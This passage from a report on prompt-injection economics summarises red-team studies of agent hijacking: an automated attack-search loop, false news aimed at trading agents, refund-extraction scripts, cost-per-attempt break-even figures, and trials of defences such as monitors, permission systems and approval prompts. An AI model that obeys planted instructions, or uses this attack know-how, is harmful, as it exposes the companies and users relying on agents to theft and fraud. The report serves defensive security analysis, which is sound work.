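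Comparisons between different tests are less reliable. According to VentureBeat, the older Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. This doesn't establish that it is more resistant than Opus 4.8, which had a 2.09% failure rate, because a model with a true failure rate of 1.5% could also withstand 200 attempts, and the attacks in the two tests may not have been equally strong.

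Outside tests are a useful check because a developer that chooses its own attacks may overlook some. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5, achieved the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Public competitions let many people attack the same agents. Dziemian and colleagues reported on a large one in 2026, and other researchers now reuse attacks from it.

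Developers have released newer models since these tests, including Fable 5.2, so the 0.41% rate may no longer apply. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. That comparison can help a buyer choose between the two models, but calculating whether an attack is profitable requires a success rate.

### A program that searches for weaknesses

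Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Hacks Agents*, automated the work of an adaptive attacker. Their program attacked Claude Code and Codex, two coding agents, but ran them on MiniMax-M2.7, Kimi-K2.6 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The results therefore don't show how well the agents resist attack with Anthropic's or OpenAI's own models. Those models directed the search instead, with Claude Opus 4.8 attacking Claude Code and GPT-5.5 attacking Codex. Each round worked as follows:

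1. One AI agent proposed a reason why an attack should work, together with a result that would refute it.
2. A second agent wrote an attack based on that reason.
3. The program ran the attack against an isolated copy of the target.
4. A third agent read the record of the run and judged whether the proposed reason explained the result.

The program kept an explanation once at least three runs had confirmed it, at least one attack based on it had succeeded, and not too many runs had refuted it. One explanation was that an agent may accept a claim of ownership in place of proof that an action is allowed. Explanations of this kind appeared in 15 of the 18 combinations of agent, model and task type.

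If a vendor blocks an instruction that worked, an attacker who understands why it worked can write a new instruction that exploits the same weakness.

Mao and colleagues then froze the explanations and tried them on new tasks, with one attempt per task and no feedback. The attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time, compared with 32.8% for the best rival search method. These averages combine different kinds of attacker, so the breakdown in the table is more useful. The table also shows how well the attacks supplied with each set of tasks worked without any search.

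| Source of the attack | Claude Code: program's attacks | Claude Code: published attacks | Codex: program's attacks | Codex: published attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a malicious user, over several messages | 77% | 65% | 75% | 55% |
| planted text | 25% | 11% | 20% | 5% |
| a mixture of both | 48% | 49% | 37% | 37% |

The program succeeded at about half the headline rate with planted text, which is the closest match to an attack on the sales manager's assistant. On the mixed tasks, it did no better than attacks anyone could download. A rival method that started from 27 strategies used in the public competition succeeded only 4% to 7% of the time with planted text, so strategies that worked elsewhere evidently may not work against a new target.

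The success rate also depended heavily on the underlying model. With planted text, the program succeeded 38% to 41% of the time against DeepSeek's model and 9% to 18% of the time against Kimi's.

Explanations that the program found by attacking one model were on average 88% as successful against a second model as those it found by attacking the second model directly, though Mao and colleagues tested this only with malicious users of Claude Code. Results varied widely between pairs of models. Explanations from DeepSeek's model worked better on MiniMax's than MiniMax's own did, while those from MiniMax's model succeeded against Kimi's only 43% of the time, compared with 71% for Kimi's own. Moving explanations from Claude Code to Codex reduced success from 44% to 38%, and moving them in the other direction reduced it from 50% to 41%.

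Reusing an attack on a different kind of task could be much harder. Explanations from the mixed tasks succeeded only 8% of the time on the planted-text tasks. A criminal could therefore spread the cost of one search over several similar products, but might have to search again to attack an agent that does a different job.

Success during the search also did not reliably predict success on new tasks. In one setting, Mao and colleagues removed an agent that reviewed the collected explanations every ten rounds. Success during the search fell only from 74% to 72%, but success on new tasks fell by 18 percentage points. A criminal who tests attacks on a private copy of an agent can easily overestimate how well the attacks will work against real victims.

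### What the search costs

The program made 594 attempts against Claude Code and 634 against Codex, fewer than any rival method. Each attempt was limited to 500,000 input tokens and 50,000 output tokens. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, each attempt would cost at most $6, and all 1,228 would cost less than $7,400. This estimate is high for the models under attack, which usually cost far less than Fable 5.2, but it leaves out the models that directed the search, which could easily cost more.

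In the planted-text attacks on Claude Code, the search program needed an average of 58 attempts for each model, at a cost of up to $348. The search raised the success rate from 11% to 25%, or about 14 more hijacked agents for every 100 attacked. It pays for itself once the number of agents attacked multiplied by the gain from each hijacking exceeds about $2,400, such as 120 targets at $20 each, 12 at $200 or two at $2,000. If the models directing the search made it ten times as expensive, a criminal would need about 1,200 targets at $20, which is still not many for an attack by email.

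These costs apply only to the search, because the victims of a real attack pay to run their own agents.

### Two measured rates in the break-even formula

The break-even formula divides the cost of an attempt by the prize. Dividing the cost by a measured success rate instead gives the smallest prize that makes an attack worthwhile. The table uses the illustrative costs from the earlier examples, $2 when the criminal has to sort through the stolen data and $0.20 when the hijacked agent does most of the searching.

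| Measured success rate | Smallest prize at $2 per attempt | Smallest prize at $0.20 per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 17.8% (Opus 4.6 operating a screen, one attempt) | $11 | $1.12 |
| 0.41% (Fable 5 on coding tasks, adaptive attacks) | $488 | $49 |

If hijacking a small company's agent yields $200, each attempt brings in an average of $35.60 before costs at the higher success rate and $0.82 at the lower one. At the lower rate, an attacker who spends $2 per attempt would therefore lose money on average. The attack would still be profitable at that rate if the company's data were worth $2,000 to the thief, or if each attempt cost only $0.20.

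The two rates come from different models and different tasks, so the gap between them doesn't measure progress between models. Neither rate comes from attacks on office assistants. Even the lower one might overstate how often criminals would succeed, because the attackers in that test could see what happened and adjust. Someone who emails an instruction to a stranger's assistant usually learns only whether the stolen data arrives.

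### False news for trading agents

An attacker can sometimes control what an agent does without giving it any instruction. *Fake News, Real Crashes* tested about 10,000 trading decisions on 15 US stocks, mostly with GPT-4o-mini, a fast and cheap model. Prompt injection changed the agent's decision 14% of the time, while false news changed it 62% of the time. A false report that the company's chief executive had been arrested worked on all 15 stocks in every run.

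The agent's job is to act on news, so a false report looks like the information it needs. In a small test on one stock, removing either the named source or the urgent wording from the arrest report cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 0%, although the claim stayed the same. Adding up to 240 other headlines to the feed didn't make a false claim less effective. A stronger model gave only partial protection, as five of the best attacks changed GPT-5's decisions 45% of the time, compared with 65% for GPT-4o-mini.

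Writing such a post with a language model costs less than $0.01. At the estimated profit of $10 per deceived agent, the break-even success rate is 0.1% against a single agent and 0.0001% against 1,000 agents that read the same feed. A post about one company rarely affects decisions about another, so the attacker needs a new post for each stock, but not for each agent.

The profit figure is much less certain than the success rates. To calculate it, the researchers assumed that half of each agent's $20,000 was borrowed and that the stocks were thinly traded. They also assumed that forced orders grow in proportion to the number of agents, because they didn't simulate a market in which many agents trade at once. To profit from moving other people's money with false news, the attacker would also need capital and quick access to the market.

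Victims did not reliably lose money, because the attacker controlled the trades but not the stock prices. In a two-month simulation on six stocks, repeated false good news left accounts an average of $1,309 better off than they would have been without the attack, mostly because one stock rose sharply. Repeated false bad news left them $309 worse off.

A similar trick could work on an AI office assistant that handles invoices. A false notice that a supplier has changed its bank account needn't look like an attempt to override the user's instructions. The criminal would also receive the payment directly, without having to trade.

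### Customers who ask for too much

A customer who persuades a service agent to grant an undeserved refund also gets money directly. Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, tested 100 scripts for such attempts on five models in ten kinds of customer service. The attacker is the agent's own user and only needs to type into the chat window.

Success depended heavily on the business. The scripts worked about 56% of the time on airline support and 28% on a hotel front desk, but only 2% to 6% on a healthcare portal, a housing chatbot and a second-hand marketplace. Success rates also varied by model, from 6.5% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 26.5% for DeepSeek v3.2. The most effective technique, splitting a forbidden request into parts that each looked harmless, worked 26% of the time.

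Suppose writing to the agent takes $2 worth of the customer's time. At a 56% success rate, the attempt pays if the concession is worth more than $3.57. At 4%, about the rate for the healthcare portal, the concession would have to be worth more than $50. Customers can also share a script that works, so others don't have to write their own.

Real customers would probably succeed less often than this. Zhang's simulated agents had no tools, so they couldn't issue refunds, and two AI judges scored only their first reply. A success means only that the agent went along with the request, and in a real deployment a later check could still stop the payment. An airline also knows its passengers' names, so it can reclaim a refund or close an account, which makes repeated attempts riskier for a customer than for an anonymous outsider. However, a real customer can keep arguing after a refusal, which the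 test didn't allow.

### Do more connections make hijacking easier?

Several of these experiments show that the success rate changes with what an agent is connected to, though none adds connections one at a time while keeping the model, the task and the attack the same. In the clearest example, VentureBeat's figures for Opus 4.6, no attempt succeeded in a restricted coding environment, but 17.8% of single attempts succeeded when the model operated a screen. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a similar difference for GPT-5.6, with attacks through tools and outside content succeeding more often than attacks in the chat window.

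In both cases, the kind of connection changed as well as the number. A screen can show an agent text from almost anywhere, including from strangers. A calculator would add a tool without giving outsiders a new place to plant instructions.

Extra tools can make an attack fail. In some of Mao and colleagues' tests, agents with about twenty built-in tools often used those tools or asked the user a question instead of touching the simulated business system that the attack targeted. The researchers removed the built-in tools because these failures looked like resistance to the attack, when the agents had only taken another route. Zhao and colleagues' finding that attacks pass less easily between unrelated tools also suggests that extra tools can hinder an attack.

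How often hijacking works also depends on how freely the agent can act. The trading researchers gave the same agent aggressive, medium and conservative trading policies and tested it under each with the same ten false news items on five stocks. The items changed its decisions 70% of the time under the aggressive policy, 55% under the medium one and 28% under the conservative one. The conservative policy cut the attack's success rate to zero on the three stocks where the agent had planned to do nothing. On the two stocks it had planned to buy, the conservative policy protected it no better than the medium one did.

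The effect on harm is more predictable. A deceived trading agent committed most of the money it controlled, and the researchers expect that amount to grow as owners entrust agents with more.

More connections therefore usually increase the harm from each successful attack, and some also make success more likely. A read-only link to records that outsiders can't edit mainly increases that harm, while a mailbox also gives outsiders a way to reach the agent. If adding the mailbox doubled both the success rate and the loss per success, the company's expected loss from the same number of attempts would quadruple.

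## Defence trials: what each measure buys and what it costs

A company can make hijackings of its AI agents rarer, limit what a hijacker can take, or end the hijacker's access sooner. Halving either the success rate or the value of what can be taken halves the attacker's expected gain. In trials, defences that lower the success rate usually reduce the agent's useful work only slightly. Defences that limit what can be taken often reduce it more, but they work better against attackers who keep trying, and some still work after an attacker has stolen a token.

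### Training a model against an attacker that learns

Developers can train a model to ignore planted instructions, but training on a fixed list of attacks may only teach it to resist that list. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, trained an attacking model and a defending model against each other:

1. They taught the attacking model from examples of successful injections.
2. The two models then competed in simulated tasks. The defender gained a point for finishing a task safely, lost 0.2 points for failing it safely and lost a full point if the attack succeeded. Each model also faced older versions of the other, so the defender kept practising against earlier attacks.
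3. The resulting attackers then tried to hijack two stronger models, and the defender learned from the runs in which those models finished the task safely.

The attacker could plant several instructions during one task and adjust each to the defender's earlier reactions. Training the defender, a small model called Qwen3.5-9B, cut the attacks' success rate from 41.3% to 0.2% and slightly improved its performance on tasks with no attack. Most of that drop came from the last step, since the success rate was still 25.8% after the second.

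The 0.2% figure is for a single attacker. When four attackers made two attempts each, at least one attempt succeeded in 5% of cases. On a separate benchmark, where GPT-5.4 wrote the attacks, training reduced the success rate only from 37.4% to 14.1%. A company that uses a model trained this way faces no added delays or approvals, but it depends on the developer to do the training.

### Filters around the model

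A company can add filters to a model that it can't retrain. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, tested several on two small open models:

| Filter | Attack success, larger model | Attack success, smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 66% |
| Written warning to the model | 55% | 65% |
| Warning, plus markers around outside text | 40% | 42% |
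| Markers, plus a detector that looks for planted instructions | 0% | 10% |

With the detector, the smaller model finished 37% of harmless tasks, compared with 50% without a defence, though this difference could be due to chance. The attacks didn't adapt to the filters. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which adaptive attackers broke twelve published defences of this general kind, most of them more than 90% of the time.

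Commercial coding agents also check the actions that the model proposes. In the July test with 720 attempts, reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 19% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex with full access, and 5.8% succeeded with an automatic reviewer. Only 0.09% succeeded against the Claude models without their filter and none with it, which leaves little basis for judging what the filter adds. In another trial, Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic's filter missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that the filter wrongly flagged 0.4% of real traffic in Anthropic's own benchmarks.

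### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Aljumaily and colleagues also tested a monitor, an ordinary program that checks every tool call and allows only what the current task needs. The models still attempted the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of runs, but the monitor let through only 1.3% and 7.7%. Benchmarks record this as a lower attack success rate, although the model was as easy to fool as before and the monitor had only limited what it could do.

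How many harmful tool calls the monitor blocks depends heavily on how it defines a task's needs. The researchers tried 33 harmful variations of tool calls. A plain list of permitted tools would have let through 27, simple checks on the inputs 18, stricter checks six, and permissions tied to the task only one. That one put a false statement in a report that the agent had to write for its task. The monitor did not reduce the larger model's useful work. The smaller model finished 71% of harmless tasks with the monitor, up from 50% without it, because the monitor blocked some of the model's own mistakes.

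The researchers knew all 13 of their tasks in advance, whereas an office assistant gets requests for which nobody has written rules. Progent, a system from 2025, has a language model write them:

1. The model reads the user's request and lists the tools the agent may call and the inputs it may use.
2. Ordinary software blocks every call that isn't on the list.
3. After a tool returns a result, the model may revise the list, since a task can depend on something the agent has just read.

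Narisetty and colleagues tried to exploit the last step with injections that presented the harmful action as necessary and already authorized, hoping that the model would add it to the list. Progent had cut the success rate of ordinary injections from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adapted ones succeeded only 2.6% of the time. The researchers suspect that the milder wording was less persuasive to the agent itself. They tried only one design on one small model, so a better attacker might exploit this weakness more successfully.

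The share of useful tasks lost under Progent depends heavily on the model that writes its rules. Its developers used GPT-4o and reported that attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. *NOMOS* (2026) puts the loss of useful tasks in that test at about three percentage points. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) ran Progent on 15 open models, most of them small. The rules let attacks through on 14 of the models, and the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 59% to 44%.

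CaMeL, another system from 2025, has the model turn the user's request into a program. Special software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks forbidden uses. In tests by Xu and colleagues, only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, but on one model 68% of the runs ended without a working program. In its developers' tests with a much stronger model, CaMeL completed 77% of useful tasks, compared with 84% without it. Companies that use small models to save money may therefore lose far more useful work when they adopt CaMeL.

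In Xu and colleagues' own system, CapLite, the model doesn't write the rules. The model sees only the user's request when it commits to a list of actions, such as sending a message or making a payment. It can then read mail and files to fill in missing details, but can't add actions. Before each action, ordinary software checks that the recipient, amount or destination appears word for word in the user's request. If the manager asks the assistant to write to "our accountant", it has to ask the manager for the address.

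No attack succeeded against CapLite in 13,935 attempts, or in smaller tests with two attacks designed to defeat it. But CapLite doesn't restrict the text of a message. If the manager asks the assistant to answer a named customer and that customer is the attacker, the reply could still contain confidential information.

Task permissions work less well for agents that type commands into a computer, because one command can do almost anything. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent to such an agent and found that Progent cut useful work by 64% to 75% on three of four models. A simplified version of CaMeL hardly changed how often attacks succeeded. Of the defences added in that test, only a specially trained model brought a measurable improvement.

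An operating system can also enforce the limits. In *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026), an agent ran in a compartment that could reach only the functions its task needed. The attack success rate fell from 46–49% to 6–7%. The model received the same list of functions with and without the limits, so the blocked connections must account for the difference.

### Following the data

Instead of writing permissions for each task, a company can set standing rules about where data may go. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, use mandatory access control, in which the system enforces rules that the agent can't change. Their system, SEAgent, works as follows:

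1. A language model labels every tool and data source by how sensitive it is and whether outsiders can write to it, and a person corrects the labels.
2. SEAgent records which results the agent has already read.
3. Before each call, it looks for a forbidden path, such as from an outsider's text to a tool that changes something important.

One rule blocks the agent from sending email after it has read highly sensitive personal data. This removes one of Willison's three conditions, the ability to send data out, only when the other two make it dangerous. But the rule doesn't consider who receives the message, so the manager couldn't have the assistant email a customer's confidential file to that customer.

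SEAgent stopped every attack in AgentDojo, where 39.1% had succeeded without it. Ji and colleagues used a different set of tasks to measure how well the agent did useful work, and false alarms were rare. The two false alarms they describe occurred when the agent consulted Wikipedia, which outsiders can edit, and then tried to record health data or book an appointment.

Another approach, described in *Twin Agent* (2026), uses one agent to read untrusted outside text and pass only short hints to a second agent, which can act. Longer hints let the second agent do more but leave more room for an attack. The design has no formal guarantee.

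The table lists the tests with known results for both security and useful work. The tests used different models and attacks, so only rows from the same researchers are directly comparable.

| Defence | Attack success without and with it | Did the attacker adapt? | Useful tasks without and with it | Time or computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-training (Zhang and colleagues) | 41.3%, 0.2% | yes | 78%, 80% | none after training |
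| Markers and detector, larger model (Aljumaily and colleagues) | 86%, 0% | no | 99%, 100% | an extra model call |
| Task monitor, larger model (Aljumaily and colleagues) | 86%, 8% | no | 99%, 99% | a software check |
| Progent (Narisetty and colleagues) | 25.8%, 4.2% (2.6% adaptive) | one design | 45%, 27% (under attack) | 15 times the model calls |
| Progent (Xu and colleagues) | 16.7%, 4.9% | no | 59%, 44% | 2.3 times the tokens |
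| CaMeL (Xu and colleagues) | 16.7%, 0.1% | no | 59%, 25% | 3.3 times the tokens |
| CapLite (Xu and colleagues) | 16.7%, 0% | two designs | 59%, 28% | 0.6 times the tokens |
| SEAgent (Ji and colleagues) | 39.1%, 0% | no | 73%, 68% | 3 to 6 seconds instead of 2 |

Nobody approved actions in the CapLite tests, and requests for confirmation counted as failures. These requests made up 8% to 12% of CapLite's failures, so a user who answered them could raise the share of completed tasks from 28% to at most about 37%.

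Lost tasks can cost more than extra computing. In Xu and colleagues' tests, Progent used about 35,000 extra tokens per task. At Claude Fable 5.2's input price, that would cost about $28 per 100 tasks. Progent also left about 16 of every 100 tasks undone. If completing each one takes $5 of an employee's time, the unfinished tasks cost $80.

### When users approve everything

Few companies can buy these systems ready-made. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that they relied on users to approve actions, often with an AI reviewer as the only alternative.

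Claude Code users accept 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic. Most requests are harmless, so Anthropic also tested whether people would refuse a dangerous one. It hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which only 13.6% of them refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 requests. Anthropic's automatic filter blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic was making the case for its filter. But even if real users refused three times as often, they would still approve more than half of such commands.

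In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise a simulated assistant that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. No attacker was involved. Participants who decided on every action blocked 60% of the excess ones. Those who first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data blocked only 40%. They had mostly chosen "ask me", and then approved two-thirds of the excess actions when the assistant asked.

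Suppose an injection succeeds 5% of the time without any approval step. Reviewers who catch 60% of hijacked actions reduce this to 2%, but reviewers who catch 13.6% reduce it only to 4.3%. If users approve everything, the rate stays at 5%.

Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a reviewer who catches 90% of bad requests at first and fewer as requests pile up. Without the task monitor, a fully hijacked agent that kept asking always got a severe action approved. Allowing only one request per task reduced the success rate to 17%. The reviewer's behaviour is an assumption, but with the monitor in place, no severe action got through however tired the reviewer was. Progent similarly simulated users who approve every change to the agent's permissions, and attacks succeeded at most 4.2% of the time.

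Asking the user for approval more often can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a person who would read five requests will click through the one that matters when there are 300. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request showed a command without explaining its effect on the files.

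A sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer where the agent can act freely, can reduce the number of permission requests. Anthropic found that it cut Claude Code's requests by 84%, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). But someone has to configure the sandbox for each new capability (Anthropic, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*), so the upkeep grows with the number of connections.

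Another defence is to limit what each approval allows. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, which sits between an agent and its MCP servers. When the agent tries to search a file, ConLeash offers the user a choice of broader or narrower permissions, such as access to that file or to its folder. It approves later calls within the chosen limits and asks the user again when a call would read more sensitive data, send data somewhere new or have a stronger effect.

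In 50 recorded work sessions, ConLeash caught 278 of 291 calls that went beyond what the user had agreed to. An ordinary "always allow" button caught none. Claude Code's auto mode caught six, but it looks for dangerous actions, and many of these calls were probably harmless. ConLeash added about five seconds per call, almost all of it for a language model to classify the call. Li and colleagues expect to avoid most of this delay by preparing the classifications in advance. Of their 16 test users, 13 said they normally clicked "always allow" just to dismiss requests. With ConLeash, a careless click may give the agent access to one folder instead of the whole disk.

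### Expiry and revocation

In all these trials the attacker worked through the agent, so the results don't show what shorter-lived tokens would achieve. In principle, a thief can use a token that expires after an hour for at most an hour, unless they also stole the refresh token.

The benefit of short-lived tokens depends on how fast a thief can copy data. Suppose a customer database holds 100,000 records and releases at most 1,000 an hour to any one token. A thief with a one-hour token gets at most 1% of the records. Without that limit, the thief may copy them all long before the token expires.

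Credentials often stay valid for years. Of the working credentials that GitGuardian found in public code in 2022, 64% still worked four years later. Companies often leave them in place because they fear replacing them will interrupt a running service. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) also reports that long-lived credentials account for about 60% of the policy violations it found. GitGuardian sells products for this problem, but other researchers found something similar. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) reports that credentials exposed on websites stayed public for an average of 12 months, and only 10% disappeared in the first month.

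The owners may not have noticed most of these leaks. Once a theft is known, vendors have usually revoked tokens within days or hours. A company can practise replacing its agents' tokens so that fear of an outage doesn't delay it in an emergency.

### Stolen tokens and compromised vendors

Defences inside the model or the assistant's software don't affect a thief who uses a stolen token directly. Many of the systems above also assume honest suppliers. CapLite treats the tools and their descriptions as trusted, SEAgent assumes that tools come from a trusted supplier, and ConLeash's threat model doesn't cover malicious MCP servers.

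| Measure | Planted instruction | Stolen token | Attacker inside the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model training and filters | fewer attacks succeed | no effect | no effect |
| Task permissions in the agent's software | limit the damage | no effect | little effect if the vendor runs that software |
| Narrow token scopes | limit the damage | limit the damage | limit the damage |
| Accepting connections only from approved addresses | no effect | blocks use from elsewhere | no effect on use from the vendor's own servers |
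| Short-lived tokens | no effect | limit the time | little effect until the intruder is out |
| Limits and alerts at the connected service | slow or reveal the theft | slow or reveal the theft | slow or reveal the theft |

The measures that help against all three attacks act at the service that holds the data. That service can limit the scope of an agent's permissions, and it can refuse to display a secret at all, as Vercel did with its sensitive variables. But scopes are coarse, and a permission to read mail usually covers the whole mailbox. A task monitor can restrict the agent to one customer's messages, so a company has reason to use both, with the narrowest scope that still allows the agent's normal work.

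### A tenfold cut in success or in reach

Suppose an attempt to hijack the sales manager's assistant costs a criminal $2 and succeeds 5% of the time. The stolen data is worth $2,000 to the criminal, and its loss costs the company $100,000. One defence cuts the success rate to 0.5%. Another limits the data the assistant can access, so that a successful attack earns the criminal only $200 and costs the company $10,000.

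In this example, if the criminal makes one attempt, either defence alone reduces the expected profit from $98 to $8. Using both makes the attack unprofitable, with an average loss of $1.

The two defences are also equally good if the criminal attacks 1,000 similar companies once each. Without a defence, 50 attacks succeed and cost the companies $5 million. Cutting the success rate leaves five thefts of $100,000, and cutting the reach leaves 50 thefts of $10,000, so the total is $500,000 either way. The same is true of repeated attacks on one company if each success does new damage, as when a criminal redirects one invoice after another.

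The two defences differ when an attacker can keep trying against one company and a single success takes everything. The table shows the company's expected loss.

| | One attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | Stolen token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither defence | $5,000 | $99,400 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Success rate cut tenfold | $500 | $39,400 | $99,300 | $100,000 |
| Reach cut tenfold | $500 | $9,900 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
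| Both | $50 | $3,900 | $9,900 | $10,000 |

Even if each attempt has only a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts will almost certainly get in, so the lower success rate only delays the break-in. Limiting the agent's reach still cuts the company's loss by 90%.

Like the earlier calculations that assumed independent attempts, the table exaggerates how much persistence helps an attacker. Narisetty and colleagues quote figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in which adaptive attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate with 100 would have been 99%. Still, an attacker was 13 times as likely to succeed with 100 attempts as with one. Retrying helps less against task permissions. Aljumaily and colleagues calculate that, on the larger model they tested, the attacker's best method would get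 past the task monitor 8% of the time with either one attempt or ten. With the warning and markers alone, success would rise from 44% with one attempt to 60% with ten.

Detection restores much of the value of a lower success rate. If the company notices the attacker after ten attempts and shuts them out, the chance of a theft is 40% at the original rate and 5% at the lower one, again close to a tenfold difference.

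Cutting an agent's reach tenfold means leaving it with access to a tenth of the value, which may not be a tenth of the files. Disconnecting nine folders out of ten achieves little if the remaining one holds the customer contracts. Some agents also can't do their job with less access. An agent that pays invoices must be able to move money, so its owner has to rely more on keeping the success rate of attacks low and capping each payment.

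The figures in the stolen-token column hold only if the mail service and the database enforce the smaller reach. If only the assistant's own software enforces it, the thief bypasses that software and the company loses the full $100,000.
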